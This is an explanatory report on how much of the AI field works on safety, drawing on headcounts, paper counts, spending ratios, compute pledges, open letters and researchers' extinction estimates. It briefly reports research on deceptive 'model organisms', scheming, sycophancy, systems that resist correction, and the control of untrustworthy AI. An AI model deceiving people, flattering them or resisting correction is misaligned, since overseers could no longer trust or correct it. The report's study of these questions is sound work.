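Many of the 500 non-technical people are not researchers, so the total of 1,100 does not measure how many people do AI safety research. The largest non-technical entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50 people. Groups that McAleese classes as advocacy, such as PauseAI, account for about 80.

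The non-technical figure grew fivefold in three years, partly because McAleese counted more broadly. In 2022, he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk, but his 2025 list includes groups with wider interests, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. He also raised his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge from about 5 people to 25. A member of the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of those worked on the governance of very powerful AI.

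### People missing from the list

Other readers thought the technical count was too low. McAleese had put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley at 10 FTEs, but one of its researchers estimated 18. The same researcher noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety, and suggested that "responsible AI" programmes at American universities might also belong on the list. Another reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

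For companies, McAleese relied on published research agendas and results, and counted only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepts that many other employees may contribute some of the time. He listed most academics by research group, which leaves out people who do safety work in groups with another main interest. He gives the example of a language-model researcher who divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. Petra, the invented researcher who spends one day a week on safety, would be left out for the same reason.

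The 2022 count included a row for about 80 independent researchers, trainees and academics outside the listed groups. The 2025 list has no such row, so the two totals are not fully comparable.

McAleese's estimates for past years have also risen. In 2022, he estimated that fewer than 50 technical researchers had worked in the field in 2016, but his 2025 chart shows more than 100 for that year. A reader suggested that he keeps finding people he had previously missed, and that the true 2025 figure might be 50–100% higher than his count, or between 900 and 1,200.

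McAleese replied that some of the revision came from a change in his model. The new model assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since the year it was founded, so DeepMind appears to have had 30 safety researchers in 2010. Inflated early figures make growth look slower than it was, so the 21% annual growth he reports for technical staff is probably too low. The two headline counts, 300 and 600, imply growth of about 26% a year, although they cover different lists.

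Another reader thought capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, safety's share of the workforce could be shrinking even as the number of safety researchers doubles every few years.

Estimates for the same year can vary widely depending on the method. In late 2022, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, used three methods to estimate the number of technical safety staff, which produced averages of 196, 267 and 580 full-time equivalents. The method behind the highest figure allowed for relevant work in university computer science. More recently, according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, the charity has estimated that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at universities and large AI companies.

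### Safety staff at the leading companies

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading AI companies how many people they had working on safety, but they declined to say. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), she turned instead to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. Its software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

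Glass.ai found 373 people working on safety at four AI companies, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column reprinted in Mint. The companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so by this count at most about 3.4% worked on safety.

Glass.ai used a broad definition. It included people who keep AI tools secure or prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as temporary research fellows and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people to report flaws. Some of these people may not be employees. However, public profiles are often vague or out of date, and many researchers at these companies have the uninformative title "member of technical staff". Glass.ai tried to include those who work on safety but probably missed some.

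OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but gave no alternative figures. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of its staff whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams' work. The objection is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the company's own count.

McAleese counted only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic six months earlier, about a third of Glass.ai's figure. Anthropic was growing quickly, but Glass.ai's broader definition probably explains most of the difference. Replacing McAleese's 85 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his technical total from 604 to nearly 900, although some of the 373 may do non-technical work.

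It is also unclear whether safety staff should be counted as a share of all employees or only of technical ones. Hiring more salespeople lowers safety's share of all staff even if no one moves from safety to capabilities. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees made up 56% of Anthropic's workforce in 2026, down from 61% a year before, because departments such as sales and finance grew faster. If the same 56% applied to all four companies, the 373 would be about 6% of their technical staff.

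IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) gives the company's total staff as about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Olson's figure of 119 dates from March 2026, and without a staff total for that month we can't calculate its exact share. It would be 13% of the 2024 total and 2% of the September 2026 total.

No newer count of safety staff at these companies, or in the field as a whole, seems to have appeared since Olson's column.

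### Where "300 against 100,000" came from

People who argue that AI safety is neglected often cite a ratio of 300 alignment researchers to 100,000 capabilities researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, popularised the ratio in 2023 in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He took the 300 from "a recent post", almost certainly McAleese's 2022 count, and called the figure plausible "if we're counting generously".

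The 100,000 figure has a weaker basis, because nobody counted the researchers. Aschenbrenner gives attendance at the ICML conference as 30,000 in 2021 and considers it plausible that at least 100,000 people worldwide do research on machine learning or AI. Conference attendance is also a poor guide to the number of researchers, because students and people from other professions attend, and many researchers miss any given conference.

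Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had already used the same figure for capabilities researchers, more than 100,000, in a 2022 Twitter thread. He compared it with about 100 safety researchers, an estimate based on roughly ten groups of ten people each. The estimate of safety researchers tripled between Todd's version and Aschenbrenner's, mainly because McAleese had counted more organisations.

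Both writers called the 100,000 "capabilities researchers", but Aschenbrenner was reasoning about everyone who does research on AI. That includes people who use standard methods to classify galaxies or predict crop yields, and who do little to make AI itself more capable. McAleese wrote in 2022 that he would put the number far lower, because he would count only researchers who push the state of the art forward. If 10,000 people met that standard and 300 worked on safety, there would be about 33 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, instead of 333.

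Aschenbrenner also gave rough figures for individual companies, which differed widely in the share of their staff working on safety. OpenAI had about 7 people out of about 400 on its scalable alignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people. DeepMind had perhaps 10–20 out of more than 1,000, and Anthropic had 20–30 working on alignment and interpretability out of somewhat over 100. About 2% of OpenAI's staff worked on these problems, compared with perhaps a quarter of Anthropic's.

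If those figures and Olson's are roughly right, the share of Anthropic's staff working on safety fell by half or more between 2023 and March 2026, since 119 people were at most 13% of a workforce that had already passed 940. Glass.ai's broader definition should have made the later share look larger. But Glass.ai may have missed many people, as Anthropic says it did.

DLD News quotes Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, as describing a "thousand-to-one gap" between spending on making AI more powerful and spending on making it safe or protecting society. His ratio compares spending, so it isn't evidence for or against a similar ratio of people.

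### How much the denominator matters

The author lists behind the AI Impacts and UCL surveys offer better-documented denominators than the 100,000. Dividing three headcounts by each of these numbers gives very different percentages:

| Safety headcount | Of 21,800 authors at leading venues | Of a guessed 100,000 researchers | Of 165,226 arXiv authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (technical, 2022) | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
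| 600 (technical, 2025) | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 1,100 (all safety work, 2025) | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

None of these percentages is an estimate of the share of AI researchers who work on safety, because the groups and years don't match. McAleese's 600 worked in 2025, while the authors at leading venues published in 2022 and the arXiv authors between 2020 and early 2024. Many of the 600 never publish at leading venues, so they are not a subset of the 21,800. The table shows only that dividing the same number of safety researchers by different totals can make one percentage almost thirty times larger than another.

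The units also differ, because McAleese counted FTEs and the survey lists counted each author as one person, whether that person had spent four years on AI or contributed a chart to one paper. If the 165,226 arXiv authors spent an average of a fifth of their working time on AI research, they would amount to about 33,000 FTEs, and 600 would be 1.8% of that total instead of 0.4%.

A proper estimate would apply one rule to both groups. For example, a team could draw a random sample of 1,000 authors from a single year and ask what fraction of their working time they spent on safety research that year. Some would again not reply, but the team could partly make up for this by reading their papers.

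### Safety work outside safety jobs, and the reverse

Headcounts based on job titles or organisations miss some people whose work makes AI safer but isn't labelled as safety work. For example, an engineer who stops a model from being tricked into revealing passwords may work in the security department, and a statistician who improves estimates of a model's uncertainty may never use the word "safety".

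These counts also include people whose work mainly improves products. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues, as part of a wider case against taking such jobs, that methods for inspecting and aligning models can help companies build and sell more generally useful systems. The essay does not show how often this happens, but reinforcement learning from human feedback is a clear example. A person who trained a chatbot this way could count as a safety researcher in one survey of jobs and a product developer in another.

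People also differ greatly in influence. Olson notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company's models should behave. She adds that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. Olson uses these examples to show that public attention can be out of proportion to staffing. They also show that a small team can matter a great deal, which makes a low headcount weaker evidence of neglect.

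Price's law is a rule of thumb that half of the work in a field comes from the square root of the number of contributors. In a field of 600 people, about 25 would do half the work. The rule is crude and may not fit AI safety, but if it is even roughly right, losing a few leading researchers could matter more than gaining a hundred newcomers.

Counting people has become less informative now that AI systems do much of the work. Financial Express reports that by August 2026 the AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked about six times as many hours as the employees did, and 19 times as many in the company's research departments. If a safety team and a capabilities team have ten people each, and agents work 5 hours for every human hour on the safety team and 20 on the capabilities team, the safety team has half the people but only 22% of the total working hours. Agents' hours may be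 worth less than people's, but a headcount omits them entirely.

### Do jobs show what researchers care about?

Olson argues that a company's commitment to safety should be judged by where it spends its money, and she treats staffing as a sign of that. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the general idea that people's choices show what they want more reliably than their statements do. A researcher can tell a survey that safety deserves more priority without giving anything up, but taking a safety job may mean a lower salary or a less promising career.

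The 70% who wanted more priority for safety research in 2023 may have meant it, even though only a few per cent at most appear to work on it. Researchers can want the field to do more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. If every AI researcher wanted safety's share of the field to rise from 1% to 5%, all of them would answer "more", and 95% would still work on something else after it did.

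Researchers can also take only the jobs that exist. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, the forum writer Prometheus describes trying to enter alignment research in 2023, when the field had suddenly become popular, and thinks starting a year earlier would have made everything far easier. Some people who train for safety work reportedly end up in capabilities jobs because they can't find a safety post or can't afford to take one. They would count as capabilities researchers even though they had tried to work on safety.

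In the same year, however, Aschenbrenner wrote that OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers, but that few great ones were working on the problem. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can reject hundreds of newcomers while it searches for a handful of experienced people. In either case, there are fewer safety researchers than both the applicants and the employer want.

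Pay and access also influence where people work. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in fields such as economics and philosophy. Moving to a company lets academics study systems that outsiders can't examine. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had co-written the review *AI Safety for Everyone*, was among the philosophers who left universities for Google DeepMind. Her move changed both employers' headcounts, but it is little evidence of whether she had come to care more or less about safety.

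The number of safety jobs is better evidence of an employer's priorities than of its employees', because the employer decides how many to create. The objection that funding determines the number of jobs is also weaker for a rich company than for a university. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. That could pay for several thousand more safety researchers if the company wanted them and could find them.

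Figures on vacancies and applications would help show which of those conditions fails. If a company advertises a hundred safety posts and half stay open for a year because too few applicants are good enough, the shortage of researchers is holding it back. If it turns away well-qualified people because it has only ten posts, the company has chosen to keep its safety team small.

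## Counting papers, money and computing power

Anyone can count published papers without asking a company which of its staff work on safety. Counting papers also picks up some of the work that headcounts miss. But no official label marks a paper as safety research, so whoever counts has to decide which papers to include.

### How to count safety papers

Most counts start with a collection of papers, sort it with search terms or software, and then check some of the results by hand.

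Search terms alone find many papers that aren't about AI safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and "align" can mean lining up two images. The search found 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones. After reading abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383, so a keyword count would have been about seven times as large. Some of the rejected papers may still have been about safety, because they also dropped papers that applied to one narrow use of AI.

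The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, tracks more scientific publications than anyone could read. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and clues such as the year of publication, and kept the rules whose picks were correct at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set, trained a classifier on those labels, tested it, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

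Newer counts use a language model to read each title and abstract. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A first pass kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics. A second pass with longer instructions dropped papers that treated the topic only as a side note, leaving 2,182 of the 3,172 safety candidates.

Silva and Oduro then had a model from a different family repeat both passes on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of first-pass decisions. They agreed on 85% of the "side note" decisions, but most candidates passed that test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.46. One of the researchers labelled the 131 cases where the models disagreed and sided with the original model in 96 of them. This check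 can't reveal mistakes that both models made.

### Why the share runs from 2% to 12%

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole was also growing quickly. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, also about 2%. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general, so they received roughly 3.5% of the field's citations.

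The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly a tenth of AI research. That implies about two million AI articles, of which safety would make up a little under 3%. The rise from 2% may be real, but the earlier "about 2%" could have been rounded down from 2.4%, and ETO changed its database between the editions. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles with American authors rose by 66%, while the number with Chinese authors rose by 365%.

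The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both estimates, because there is no accepted way to identify AI articles either, as ETO's *New features* points out. The database also leaves out research without an English title or abstract, and research that companies and militaries don't publish, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

Safety's share has grown much faster at the leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Only 9 papers, or 0.3%, were about safety in 2019. The share rose to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure represents 999 safety papers and excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Silva and Oduro found a similar rise at their ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The two results are not fully independent, since both projects used models from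 the Chinese company DeepSeek and similar lists of safety topics.

These conference counts give a higher share than ETO's, despite using a narrower definition, in large part because they include more recent papers. Between 2019 and 2023, only about 0.9% of papers at the three conferences were about safety, roughly half ETO's figure for almost the same years. Most of the growth came after 2023, and ETO's data end in 2024.

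ETO counts work as safety research if it helps AI systems do their intended job in the real world "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes protecting systems against misleading inputs, explaining their decisions, and removing unwanted bias. Silva and Oduro reserve "safety" for work on highly capable systems, such as aligning them or preventing their misuse. A paper by Petra, the invented researcher who makes image models harder to fool, would probably count as safety under ETO's definition but as "reliability" under Silva and Oduro's.

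Even ETO's broad definition excludes most research on privacy. It would also exclude a paper on how widespread AI might destabilise governments, because ETO counts only the direct effects of a deployed system. For the same reason, it could leave out work on the concentration of power.

When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers in their review by type of risk, the largest group was about noise and outliers in data, such as blurred photographs that cause a classifier to fail. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including systems that resist correction, and it contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. A count limited to that group would leave out most of what they consider safety research. They did not calculate what share of all AI papers were about safety, and their search ended in November 2023.

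Adding ethics has a similar effect. Silva and Oduro classed 6.0% of the papers from 2025 as ethics, so safety and ethics together made up 12.4%. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that, in a set of 6,442 papers, 44.6% were purely safety, 45.9% purely ethics and 9.5% mixed.

The share is also higher when the total includes fewer papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked only at papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from five large companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers, or 12.5%, as research on safety and reliability.

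| Count | Papers covered | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | Safety, broadly defined | about 2% |
| ETO, calculated from its figures | AI articles in English, 2019–2024 | Safety, broadly defined | just under 3% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2025 | Safety of highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | ICLR and ICML, 2026 | Safety of highly capable systems | 8.3% |
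| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2025 | The same, plus ethics | 12.4% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability | 12.5% |

Few of these papers are directly about catastrophes. Of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Work on interpretability may still help to prevent a catastrophe, but the share of research on human extinction is far below 6.4%.

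The conference papers also show that much safety research happens outside the organisations on lists such as McAleese's. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The project estimates that it missed about a tenth of such links, but including them would barely change the share. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers whom a headcount of safety organisations would miss.

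### What the leading companies publish

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on ways to develop AI without large-scale accidents or misuse, or between two and three a month for all three companies together.

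The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving human feedback methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Another 19 were about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. One was about "model organisms", small models that researchers make deceptive to study them, and none was about controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies also have commercial reasons to work on human feedback. Without that group, 49 papers remain.

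The count is easy to get wrong. An earlier version left out some papers because of a fault in the code, which the team then corrected. Arthur Conmy, commenting on a forum post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, estimated that the data still missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. Another reader in the same discussion objected to counting papers at all, since one paper may report a year's work by twenty people and another a weekend experiment.

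Companies also keep some safety research unpublished, because competitors could use a technique that makes models both safer and more capable, and details of a defence can help attackers get around it. Delaney and colleagues add that writing a paper takes effort. A company could therefore double its safety research and still publish less.

The study did not compare the 80 papers with the companies' total output, but Strauss and colleagues give figures for a rough comparison. They list 383 safety papers and 2,157 others from the five companies, and 795 safety papers and 6,104 others from the six universities. (They label the larger numbers "all generative AI", but the totals add up to 9,439 only if these exclude the safety papers.) On that reading, safety and reliability made up about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' share may be higher partly because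 they publish so little of their capabilities research. A firm that publishes its safety work but keeps its best training methods secret will have a high share of safety papers, however it divides its budget.

### Spending ratios of thousands to one

Money is harder to trace than papers, and published ratios of capability spending to safety spending differ more than tenfold. According to Shortform's *#1079*, a summary of a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, Stuart Russell has said that for every dollar spent on making AI safe, $2,000 goes into making it more powerful. Harris has also cited a ratio of 1,000 to one. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts the ratio between 200 and 1,200 to one, depending on how spending is counted. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives roughly 100 or 150 to one.

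EA Crux Project compares more than $100 billion a year of investment in AI capabilities with $700 million to $1.25 billion of safety spending. The investment firm Air Street reports in *The State of AI 2025* (Air Street Press, 2025) that 11 major American safety organisations would together spend $133 million in 2025, less than the leading AI companies spend in a day. Dividing the same $100 billion by $133 million raises the ratio to about 750 to one, but the $133 million leaves out universities, government institutes and the safety teams inside AI companies.

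The capability side can grow even more, because it often includes data centres. Suppose an invented company spends $20 billion in a year on building data centres, $3 billion on computing power for research and for training new models, and $1 billion on the pay of its capabilities researchers. It also spends $40 million on the pay of its safety researchers and $60 million on computing power for them. All these ratios describe the same company:

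| Capability spending | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, research computing and pay: $24 billion | Pay only: $40 million | 600 to 1 |
| Research computing and pay: $4 billion | Research computing and pay: $100 million | 40 to 1 |
| Pay only: $1 billion | Pay only: $40 million | 25 to 1 |

The 600-to-one ratio compares spending on data centers, which will last for years and are used mostly to answer customers' questions, with a single year's salaries. It shows how much money is going into AI, but it's a poor guide to how a company divides its research. The 40-to-one ratio is more informative because it counts the same kinds of cost on both sides. It still depends on whether the company counts work such as RLHF as safety or capability, which could move a large sum from one side to the other.

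Estimates of safety spending often start from published grants, as in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Grants are a reasonable guide to what charities spend, but they leave out what companies pay their own staff. A more complete count may be coming. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt in spring 2026 to list every safety organisation's staff and yearly spending for MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. The count relied almost entirely on public information and covered the period just before what the notes describe as a "flood" of new funding, so it may soon be out of date.

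The economist Charles Jones has estimated how much society ought to spend on reducing the risk, which no ratio shows by itself. According to Stanford GSB (2026), he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the danger, how soon it might come and how well prevention would work. The optimal spending came out at slightly more than 8% of GDP. He estimates that the United States gave up around 4% of GDP at the height of the pandemic to fight a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected. Eight per cent of American GDP is more than $2 trillion a year, many times everything EA Crux Project counts as AI investment. The result depends heavily on the assumption that spending reduces the risk, and nobody knows how much spending on safety research would reduce it.

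### A third of the research budget

The best-known proposal to spend a fixed share of AI research budgets on safety is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

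The 2024 paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argued that capabilities were advancing faster than safety, and cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. It listed several problems that needed breakthroughs, including how to oversee AI systems more capable than their supervisors and how to understand the internal workings of such systems. Without these breakthroughs, according to the paper, a careful developer would have to either build unsafe systems or fall behind rivals willing to take more risks.

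The one-third target applies only to research and development spending. The invented company above has a research budget of $4.1 billion, so it would need to spend about $1.4 billion on safety and ethics, nearly fourteen times what it spends now. If data centres counted as research, it would need to spend about $8 billion. Including "ethical use" also makes the target easier to reach, because a company could count work on bias and privacy that many safety researchers would leave out.

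There may be too few good safety researchers to spend so much money well, at least at first. A company could also meet the target just by relabelling its RLHF team as safety spending. But companies would still have to publish a definition of safety spending and a figure for it. No leading AI company seems to have published a breakdown that would show whether it meets the target.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

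In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new OpenAI team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, led by the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

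OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, though people often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power. If the company's computing power grew tenfold in four years, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. The wording also didn't specify whether the team would get its share evenly or mostly at the end, so a small allocation in the first year might not have broken the promise.

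Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups, where some of the work continued. OpenAI never published how much computing power the team used, so outsiders can't calculate how far short of 20% it fell.

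The pledge was still unusually useful as a measure because it named a share of a scarce resource, which the company's own staff could check. A company risks little by saying that safety is its highest priority. Companies have not generally become more open since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that transparency about the most capable general-purpose models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

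### When AI agents do the research

Researchers used to need computing power mainly to run their experiments. Now it also runs AI agents that can plan experiments, write the code and analyse the results, and this labour is not included in counts of researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which AI agents acted as alignment researchers. They tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Researchers could already measure these faults, so the agents had a score to improve. It is less clear how well agents would do on problems where nobody yet knows what to measure.

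OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, which is more than many researchers earn. OpenAI's own cost is lower, since it charges customers more than it spends running its models. At list prices, the entire $133 million budget of the 11 American safety organisations would pay for this level of AI use by about 220 researchers.

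A company could reduce safety's share of its research without dismissing anyone, by letting its capabilities researchers use more AI. AI agents may also make paper counts less informative, since one person with a few thousand dollars of computing may soon be able to produce a paper that once took a group six months.

The share of computing power that goes to safety may become a better measure than the share of people or papers, because it would include work done by AI agents. It would also show what a company gives up for safety, since a chip that is testing a model for deception can't train the next model at the same time. Measuring it would still require a rule for training runs that serve both safety and capability, such as one that teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests.

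A company could show more clearly how much of its computing power goes to safety by reporting chip hours by team, with separate totals for research, training new models and serving customers. It could then say how many of the research hours went to teams whose main aim is safety, and describe the mixed cases. Companies already need records like these to allocate chips among teams, but they rarely publish them.

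## What open letters, resignations and public statements show

AI companies publish little about how they divide their staff and computing power, and the main surveys reached few of their researchers. Much of what outsiders know about opinion inside these companies therefore comes from people who chose to sign a letter, resign in public or give an interview. Their statements are evidence of what they believe, but not of what share of researchers agree with them.

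### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also backed it, as Benton (2026) notes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

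Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, did not sign. He answered that superhuman AI ranked far down any list of existential risks, mainly because it did not yet exist. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, argued that the field should speed up because AI would help people survive pandemics and climate change. Some AI ethics specialists had already objected to a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that talk of hypothetical dangers drew attention away from exploited workers and the concentration of power.

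The May statement contained no probability, deadline or policy, so researchers could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%, and chief executives could sign it without promising to slow down.

In October 2025, the signatories of a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, went much further. They asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and public figures including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The three chief executives had not signed when it was launched. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy.

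A researcher might refuse to sign a letter because she thinks the danger is small, thinks no government could enforce a ban, or never signs letters. The list of names looks the same in each case. Asking a random sample of researchers whether they agree with the text would measure the share who do, as polls of American voters and Harvard students did for the one-sentence statement of 2023.

A July 2026 letter is more informative because its signatories came from a limited group, employees of frontier AI companies. More than 1,300 of them signed it, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), which describes the letter as a call for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes it as a request for the American government to coordinate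 a global slowdown.

Earlier in 2026, Glass.ai counted more than 11,000 employees at four of the leading companies, so the signatories were at most about 12% of the staff. Support could be much higher, since people can agree with a letter without signing it. Glass.ai also found only 373 people working on safety at those companies, so unless it missed a great many, most signatories did other work.

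### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves.

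Hinton told the BBC that week that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, and elsewhere he has called such probabilities wild guesses. Hinton was judging a figure already in the news, so his remark adds less than a separate estimate would.

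Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI much higher, at about 50% (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He wrote that he was "not claiming precision". The figure reflects his view that the basic disputes about AI remain open and that researchers are unlikely to settle them in time, which is why he wants a pause now.

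| Person | Position in autumn 2026 | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Independent academic | 10% "not unreasonable" | The same |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | at least 10% | Human extinction, no deadline given |
| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | 25% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% (in 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" |
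| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution, a non-profit | about 50% | Everyone dies because of AI |

Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 10% median for loss of control in the AI Impacts survey. Hubinger is more pessimistic than the comparison suggests, because the survey question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but lose power.

AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Among the 1,489 people who answered the question on extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18%. The median had doubled since 2023 if this was the general version of the question. An estimate of 10% with no deadline is therefore close to typical among people who answer such surveys, while Irving's 50% is far above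 it.

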